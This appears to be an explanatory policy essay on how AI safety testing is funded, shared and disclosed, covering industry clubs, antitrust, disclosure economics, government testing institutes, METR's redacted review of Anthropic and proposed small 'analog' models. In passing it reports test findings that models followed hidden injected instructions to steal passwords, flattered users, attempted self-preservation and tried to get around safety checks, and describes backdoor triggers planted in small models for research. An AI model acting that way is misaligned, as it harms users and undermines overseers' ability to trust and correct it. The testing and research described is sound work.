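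On 3 December the White House met the companies that had signed the president's AI accord, including SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The accord may get auditors into more companies than SAFA will, and sooner. But each company apparently hires its own auditor, so the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues studied in Gujarat remains. The companies will also have to choose their auditors before SAFA is likely to have certified any.

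### What earlier clubs have paid for

SAFA's founders already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created in 2023. In Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, the four companies promised to develop evaluations and a public library of solutions. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit that identifies good safety practices, supports research and helps its members share information with one another and with governments. These activities don't require it to judge a member's model.

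That probably explains why the Forum has attracted more developers than SAFA. In July TechCentral described xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the Forum, which Meta joined in 2024. A developer that expects to learn from its rivals has good reason to join such a group and risks little by doing so.

The Forum's members and several philanthropic partners also pledged more than $10 million to an AI Safety Fund for independent researchers, The Decoder reported in 2023. Even if the four companies had split the first $10 million equally, with nothing from the philanthropic partners, each would have paid only $2.5 million. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed levy would have raised at least four times as much from each large company.

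The fund is therefore good evidence that competing developers will pool some money for research they don't control. It is much weaker evidence that they would pay for regular testing of every frontier model, which would cost far more and might delay their products.

MLCommons, an engineering consortium, has more experience running shared tests. It is best known for MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems run AI. Companies that submit results can inspect one another's submissions. Customers use the scores to choose what to buy, so each chip maker wants a good score and has a strong reason to catch competitors cheating.

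Safety tests may not work as well in this kind of club. Few customers choose a chatbot based on how little it would help a terrorist, so a developer that scores poorly or doesn't take part loses fewer sales. MLCommons does have a safety benchmark, AILuminate, and keeps its official questions secret. The benchmark measures how often chatbots give harmful answers to single questions, so it can't show what an agent might do over several hours of work.

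OpenAI also supports Appia, a project that would turn international standards into open specifications for outside assessors. OpenAI expects the specifications to make evidence from different organisations easier to reuse (*Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*). Open specifications are close to a pure public good, since anyone can use them. They are also much cheaper to produce than the tests themselves, so a few companies may be willing to pay for them even if others free ride.

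### Who should write the standards

Amodei supports strict testing but wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the legal power to block unsafe models. Anthropic is still helping to plan SAFA. This is a reasonable position because SAFA could start work while Congress argued about an agency.

Congress could see SAFA as a reason to do nothing. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, warns that a process limited to the companies gives governments "cover to appear to be doing something", TechCentral reports. He also said that a voluntary standard is only a suggestion, and that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee succeeded because countries that ignored their standards faced real consequences.

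Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work by who can safely fund it. Developers could fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, but no AI company's money should influence the standards that define what counts as "safe" or "tested". They would have institutions with a record of serving the public run the evaluations, and suggest combining the RAND Corporation's knowledge of national security with the Center for Democracy & Technology's knowledge of civil rights.

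They would also write multiyear agreements that tied developers' payments to testers' access, including access to models used only internally. A developer then couldn't quietly end that access while it kept paying. METR's arrangement with Anthropic has no such protection.

This division makes economic sense. Shared tools are expensive to build but cheap to reuse, so developers save money by paying for them together. Standards probably cost much less to write, so taxpayers or donors could fund them. If industry money is kept out of the standards, members also lose their most obvious way to make the tests easy.

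Tools and standards may be harder to keep apart. If developers pay for software that measures hacking skill but not for software that measures how well a model deceives people, standards writers will have little to say about deception. A public body could reduce this problem by deciding which tools the developers' money funds.

Gadinis thinks accounting offers a better model than FINRA. In 1973 the accounting profession set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for 25 years it was essentially a club. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until it changed. In 2001 the members of the standards board became full-time employees, gave up their ties to accounting firms and began to be paid by a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has no other power over it. More than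 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

This history suggests that an industry club can become independent if somebody with power makes that a condition of recognition. The change took almost three decades. Good standards also aren't enough: the United States had an accounting standards board with a similar design when Arthur Andersen was approving Enron's accounts, but Enron could still choose and pay its auditor.

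### What antitrust law allows

Agreements among competitors must comply with antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids those that unreasonably restrain competition, so a court might see a promise to slow AI development as a promise to produce less. According to the law firm Holland & Knight in *AI Pacing Agreements*, an existing law on cooperative research would only partly protect such an agreement.

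In September Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let competing developers have certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption while also lobbying for new regulations, because the combination could protect them from challengers. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving his personal opinion.

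Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He suggested existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that his department was considering new guidance. The guidance would probably be modeled on a 2014 statement in which the department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law.

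By that reasoning, developers could probably pay for a joint test, report safety incidents to one another and share the weaknesses they find in their models. Discussing release dates, planned investments or how fast to improve their models would be riskier. Mondaq also advises companies to check whether their collaboration would shut out competitors. Exclusion could become a problem for SAFA if customers came to rely on its approval.

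So antitrust law is a fairly small obstacle to sharing the cost of tests, but a much larger one to some of the ways developers might act on the results. Hassabis's original proposal would let the standards body coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Three companies that privately agreed to slow down would be in a much weaker legal position than companies following a government agency's orders.

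Government supervision has protected financial firms from antitrust law. In Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC had the power to supervise them. SAFA would have no such supervisor, so going ahead without the government has a legal disadvantage as well as a practical one.

The companies have since asked for more protection. In October, Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. New guidance from the Justice Department would be easier to get, but it wouldn't stop states or private parties from suing. A new lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow AI's progress, according to The Legal 500's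 *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

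## Who sees the results, and what keeps them from being shared

Antitrust law leaves developers fairly free to exchange test results, but developers and governments have other reasons to withhold results, which depend on who would see them.

| Audience | What it could do with a result | Main reasons to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Fix the model | Leaked test questions, classification |
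| Regulator | Delay or restrict the release | Liability, penalties, trade secrets |
| Rival developers | Look for the same fault in their own models | Trade secrets |
| Allied governments | Protect their own systems | Classification |
| Public | Choose products, check the testers' work | Dangerous detail, lost sales, liability |

A developer normally sees the results of tests on its own model, but a government can withhold its findings from the developer. Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share classified assessments with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Testers also don't show developers the questions in held-out tests.

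A developer may hesitate to give a regulator bad news because the regulator could delay the product. A written report can also hurt the developer in court, since it shows what the developer knew about a danger and when. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) mentions lawsuits over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco in which a company's failure to disclose a risk became an issue.

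The public is the hardest audience to satisfy because a published report is available to customers, independent scientists and would-be attackers alike.

### Why silence can hide a bad result

If customers assume the worst about a developer that publishes nothing, the developer may gain nothing by hiding a bad result. Economists call the extreme version of this argument "unravelling". Suppose everyone knows that every developer has tested its model. The developer with the best result publishes it. Customers then think less of the others, so the developer with the next-best result publishes too, and this continues until only the developer with the worst result has not published.

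Polinsky and Shavell point out that this no longer holds if some companies haven't tested, because a developer that withholds a bad result then looks just like one that never ran the test.

Developers can hide bad results most easily when few of them test. Suppose 100 developers each have a model, half of the models are dangerous, and a test always gives the right answer. If 50 developers test, 25 get good results and publish them, and 25 get bad results and keep quiet. Including the 50 that didn't test, 75 developers are silent, and 50 of those have dangerous models. A silent developer's model therefore has a 67% chance of being dangerous, up from 50% before any testing, which is evidence of danger but not proof. If 90 developers had tested, the chance would be 91%.

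Outsiders can't draw even this weak conclusion about a test they have never heard of. In October 2024 the US standards institute NIST and the company Humane Intelligence ran an exercise at a conference in Virginia, where about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems. The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. For example, Meta's Llama would explain how to join terrorist groups if someone asked in Russian or Gujarati.

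NIST finished its report but never published it. People familiar with the matter said officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. Company representatives had attended the testing, so those companies could fix their own systems, but other developers couldn't check theirs for the same weaknesses. The following July, the new administration's AI plan called for the same kind of testing, so taxpayers may end up paying for it twice.

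### When a duty to disclose stops the test

The obvious remedy is to make developers disclose whatever they find. Polinsky and Shavell show why this can backfire.

Suppose a test costs a developer $1 million. A good result would bring in $4 million from reassured customers, while a bad one would cost $5 million in lost sales if anyone learned of it. The two results are equally likely. If the developer may keep a bad result quiet, and nobody holds its silence against it, its expected gain is

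½ × 4 + ½ × 0 − 1 = +1

so it runs the test. If it must disclose either result, its expected gain is

½ × 4 − ½ × 5 − 1 = −1.5

so it doesn't test, and the disclosure rule produces nothing to disclose.

Developers have more reason to test voluntarily when customers are suspicious of those that don't share results. Suppose silence costs a developer $1 million in sales whether or not it has tested. Testing then brings an expected gain of $0.5 million, while not testing brings a loss of $1 million. Testing leaves the developer $1.5 million better off than not testing, compared with $1 million if customers weren't suspicious.

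Even if a government or a pooled fund covered the whole $1 million cost of the test, a developer that had to disclose the results would still expect to lose $0.5 million, so it would turn the test down. This limits what any of the funding proposals can achieve while testing is voluntary. A developer deciding whether to give a government institute access to its model faces the same calculation if the institute intends to publish the results.

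A regulator can prevent this by requiring both the test and disclosure of its result. Suppose it is worth $2 million to the public to learn that a model is safe and $10 million to learn that it is dangerous.

| Rule | Does the developer test? | Developer's expected gain | Public's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer may stay silent | Yes | $1 million | $1 million |
| Developer must disclose any result | No | 0 | 0 |
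| Developer must test and disclose | Yes | –$1.5 million | $6 million |

The developer loses $1.5 million under the last rule, but it will accept this if it expects to earn more than that from the model.

Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure should be compulsory if the government can perfectly control how much companies test. They doubt it can, because regulators don't know enough about what a test would cost or reveal. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, for instance, but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists fire, but not whether its smoke is poisonous. An AI developer could similarly pass every required test and avoid testing for dangers the rules don't mention.

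If the government can't order the right tests, either voluntary or mandatory disclosure may be the better rule. More companies test when they can stay silent about the results, so customers hear more good news, whereas mandatory disclosure also gives customers the bad news but from fewer tests.

Three differences between this theory and frontier AI affect the choice. First, Polinsky and Shavell assume that testing one company's product reveals nothing about another's. AI developers do learn from one another's bad results, which strengthens the case for disclosure. Second, allowing silence in their theory brings out more good news, but with biological weapons, the bad news matters much more. Third, companies in the theory can't improve a product after testing it, whereas an AI developer that privately discovers a fault can often fix it before anyone gets hurt, which favours some secrecy.

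In theory, strict liability could make the disclosure rule unimportant. Customers wouldn't care about a product's risk because the company would compensate them for any harm, so bad news wouldn't reduce sales. This wouldn't work for an AI disaster, because most victims wouldn't be customers and the developer couldn't afford to pay them all.

### Clinical trials that nobody reports

Drug regulation requires both testing and disclosure. Companies can't sell a new drug in the United States without running clinical trials, and a 2007 law requires the sponsors of many trials to register them publicly and post the results, usually within a year of completion. Registration lets outsiders see which results are missing.

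DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of the trials, and either on time or late for 64%. Across all the trials, including those still unreported, the median time from completion to reporting was 424 days, about two months longer than the law allows. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors.

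The government did little to enforce the law, which allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, for a sponsor that ignores an official notice for 30 days. It had not fined anyone when DeVito and colleagues published their study. The Food and Drug Administration issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law.

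An AI reporting law would need shorter deadlines, since a developer may replace its model several times in 424 days. It would also benefit from a public register in which the developer recorded, before testing began, which danger it was testing for, who would run the test and when. The regulator could hide the entry until the model's release so that rivals wouldn't learn about the model early. A developer could still withhold a result, but it couldn't deny running the test.

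A register wouldn't make anyone run an unwelcome test. Drug companies still avoid optional trials that might go badly, as Lewis and colleagues complained. California's SB 53 has a similar gap, because developers choose their own tests and can run an easier one if they expect bad results from a demanding one. The EU's duty to test comes closer to closing this gap, although developers still have a good deal of influence over how they test.

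### The American halt to publication

Governments can also withhold results. Until June 2026, CAISI published some of its assessments. One from 2025 compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. That DeepSeek model was also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow hidden instructions to work against its user, for instance by stealing passwords.

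A company choosing a model could use these figures without paying for a test. But the assessment also suited the government, whose Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced it by saying that "American AI dominates". Officials, like companies, may be more willing to publish results that make them look good.

In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISSI to stop publishing while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISSI kept testing models for use inside the government. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing.

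Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISSI publish again "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and CAISSI still wasn't publishing in November.

The administration can reasonably argue for secrecy about hacking, because a detailed report on a model that can break into computers might help criminals do the same. But this risk justifies removing the dangerous details, not halting every assessment. The DeepSeek figures would give limited help to an attacker, who could download the models and test them directly.

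The executive order also called for a voluntary framework for testing new models. The White House finished the framework by early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was expected to cover confidentiality, security and other terms of the government's access to unreleased models. The order classifies the process for measuring hacking ability, but it doesn't require the government to keep the framework secret.

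AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. According to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*, officials told companies that they planned to review only closed models, whose developers don't publish the underlying code. If so, the government will have to rely on other tests for open models, which nobody can recall after release.

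Governments often keep the details of a test secret so that the companies taking it can't prepare for it. In this case the companies can read the framework, but others can't, including independent researchers, state regulators, smaller developers and allied governments.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the test results or reveal who took part. OpenAI's Sam Altman volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". But a developer whose review went badly could say nothing, and customers wouldn't know whether it had failed the review or never taken part.

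The Center for Democracy and Technology asked the White House to release the framework. By 3 September, federal agencies also faced a lawsuit (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Publishing the rules on who takes part, who sees the results and when the government must warn the public would help attackers very little. The government could still classify the hacking tasks.

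### Sharing between governments

Governments can save money by exchanging results, especially from expensive trials. CAISI and Britain's AISI already have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and tests, Transformer reports. Both institutes have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with access to material including the companies' training data and the classifiers that filter dangerous requests, according to CyberScoop.

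The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the European Union launched in November 2024, has run tests jointly. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1. A second exercise tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili. This divides the work sensibly, because each country can supply speakers of its own languages and everyone can use the results.

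The developers of all three models had already published the weights, so the institutes didn't need anyone's permission to run them. Joint exercises on such models can improve methods and show whether institutes get the same answer from the same test. Evidence on an unreleased model is much harder to share, because the developer and its government can both object.

In September 2026 the American government did object. Politico reported on the 24th that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the request came from Cairncross's office and that a senior official described it as existing policy for every new frontier model. A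 British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Anthropic had not given AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying the model was available only to certain American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said AISI still had early access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

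The White House said it wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. This makes some sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, since whoever gets it first can attack systems that others haven't yet repaired. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the June executive order already included a plan for the US government to see such models before any other trusted partner.

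But the delay is also bad for Americans. AISI found several of the vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic listed for earlier models. If a developer allows 30 days for testing and the American review takes 20, AISI has only 10 days left to find faults before release. The two institutes could instead start testing at the same time, and AISI could agree to report any flaw in American systems to Washington first.

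The administration soon changed its mind and let American developers give AISI early access again, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed in the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor the White House immediately confirmed this. Even if the report is right, the episode shows that Britain's access depends on American policy as well as on the developers' goodwill. A British regulator that relied entirely on AISI's pre-release tests could lose its evidence at short notice.

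### Developers testing each other's models

Rivals can share test results too. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's models and published what they found, as Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* describes.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, willingness to help with dangerous actions, attempts at self-preservation and attempts to get around safety checks. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did about as well as Anthropic's own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 raised concerns. Every model except o3 flattered users to some extent. OpenAI tested whether Anthropic's Claude models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, whether they resisted manipulation and whether they made up facts. They did well on conflicting instructions and often declined to answer when they might be wrong.

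Each company let a competitor publish criticism of its products, which is more than a disclosure law would normally achieve. The exchange also avoided Arrow's problem of selling information, since neither company had to price its findings before the other saw them. A rival is also an unusually capable tester because it has its own tests, plenty of computing power and a commercial interest in finding faults.

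That commercial interest can also make a rival a less trustworthy tester. A company might choose tests on which its own models do well. Two companies that expect to test each other again might go easy on each other. Publishing the full methods would help with both problems, because outsiders could repeat the tests.

The exchange covered models that customers could already use. Anthropic didn't test OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5. Giving a rival an unreleased model would be much riskier, because the rival could learn from it or copy its behaviour. Earlier in the month the results came out, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use. If the two companies couldn't agree about ordinary access, they would probably need a neutral tester for anything more sensitive.

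### METR's redacted review

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and it saw far more of the company's secrets than any rival would. The speed-up matters to regulators because faster progress leaves them less time to test each model and prepare for its risks.

Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with staff. It withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

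METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it. The published version, quoted at length in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still describe its access, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say whether its findings depended on that material. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

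Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Both reasons are plausible. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, hiding it protects Anthropic's lead and may also slow a dangerous race. Readers can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction, or whether Anthropic removed some passages merely because they were embarrassing. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it another reason to care about what the report revealed.

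The review was still useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report understated how much progress was accelerating. Readers of the public version alone could not have discovered this. METR's donors, not Anthropic, paid for the work, and every government can now use the finding.

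But a government can't use the redacted evidence to judge whether METR's estimate is closer to 1.3 or 3. The simplest improvement would be to send the full report in confidence to a regulator, which could then check METR's reasoning without giving the roadmap to Anthropic's rivals. Thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the report. That would have a similar effect, though a congressional committee might find it harder than a specialised agency to keep secrets.

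### Showing each audience only what it needs

Under tiered disclosure, different readers see different amounts of the same evidence. Anthropic did this when METR (2026) reviewed its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

The same approach could work for a test of whether a model can get dangerous DNA past a commercial screen. The regulator would receive everything, including the method. DNA makers would learn enough to fix their screens, and rival developers would get a warning to test their own models. The public would learn that the test took place, who ran it and how serious the problem was.

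Tiered disclosure can also reduce the conflict that Polinsky and Shavell describe. In the example above, the developer refuses to test because a bad result would cost it $5 million once it became public. If only a regulator sees the result, the cost might be $1.5 million for repairs and a short delay. The developer's expected gain is then

½ × 4 − ½ × 1.5 − 1 = +0.25

so it tests voluntarily, and the regulator finds out about the danger. With these numbers, the developer will test as long as telling the regulator costs it less than $2 million.

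This may be the best argument for confidentiality, but a regulator that promises never to act on bad news can't protect anyone, even if developers share plenty of it. H.R. 9363, the bill to expand CAISSI, goes too far by preventing the government from using what developers share to regulate them. And if a regulator orders expensive repairs or blocks a release, the cost to the developer may exceed $2 million, so testing would again have to be compulsory.

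Each additional organisation that receives the full report also makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with five organisations and 33% with twenty. The most dangerous details should therefore go to very few people, but a wider group can safely see the scores.

Someone also has to decide what belongs in each tier. Anthropic decided this for METR's report, but a developer with that power can hide embarrassing passages along with dangerous ones. A regulator could settle disputes over redactions and set an expiry date for those that protect only trade secrets. Training secrets may be worth little after two years, but instructions for making a virus would still be dangerous, so redactions that hide them shouldn't expire.

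Tiered disclosure works best when the public knows that the other tiers exist. A summary should reveal that the developer withheld evidence and which conclusions depend on that evidence, as METR's report did. Otherwise, readers may assume a reassuring summary is complete.

### Small models that anyone can test

Developers could give everyone something to test instead of sharing more test results. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI company Martian, propose that any developer releasing a frontier model should also have to release a small "analog" of it.

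The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the frontier model. The developer would train it on the same data and then train it on the frontier model's outputs, a process called distillation. The developer would publish the analog's weights one to three months after deploying the frontier model, under a licence that let researchers use them freely.

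Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, most of it for training. That is less than a fortieth of the $4 million test in the earlier examples. An analog 5% the size of a trillion-parameter model would have 50 billion parameters and cost more, but the cost would still be small compared with that of training a frontier model.

The analog would be close to a pure public good. Any number of researchers could experiment on it without asking the developer, and the developer couldn't redact what they found. This would especially help people who study a model's internal workings, because they need the weights, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't give them.

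The proposal depends on whether findings from a small model apply to a large one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite experiments with a "steering vector", an adjustment to a model's internal activity that changes its behaviour. Researchers planted a hidden trigger that made a model with half a billion parameters misbehave, then found a vector that almost eliminated the misbehaviour. After they adapted the vector for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to less than 5%. Another team transferred vectors from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

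These results are encouraging, but the models differed in size by at most about eightfold, while an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the frontier model. The experiments also transferred a repair from one model to another, rather than using a small model to predict what a large one can do. The frontier model might be able to help a novice make a virus even if the analog can't, because larger models usually have more knowledge and skill.

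Analogs would therefore be more useful for developing methods than for deciding whether to release a particular model, and they would also arrive too late for that decision. A regulator would still need results from the frontier model itself, though researchers might already have used earlier analogs to improve the tests.

Releasing weights publicly also carries a risk. A small model that had learned from a much larger one might retain some dangerous knowledge, and users could remove its safeguards. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security check before release. That check would be another pre-release test, and the developer would have a reason to find nothing wrong if failing the check would delay a model it was legally required to publish.

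Developers would probably object that analogs reveal too much about how they train their models. Under the proposal, they could keep their detailed training data secret but would provide a general description of it and either the training scripts or equivalent documentation, which rivals could study as easily as academics. A regulator could first try the idea with models that developers have already replaced, whose secrets are worth less, and check whether researchers' findings on the analogs also hold for the originals.
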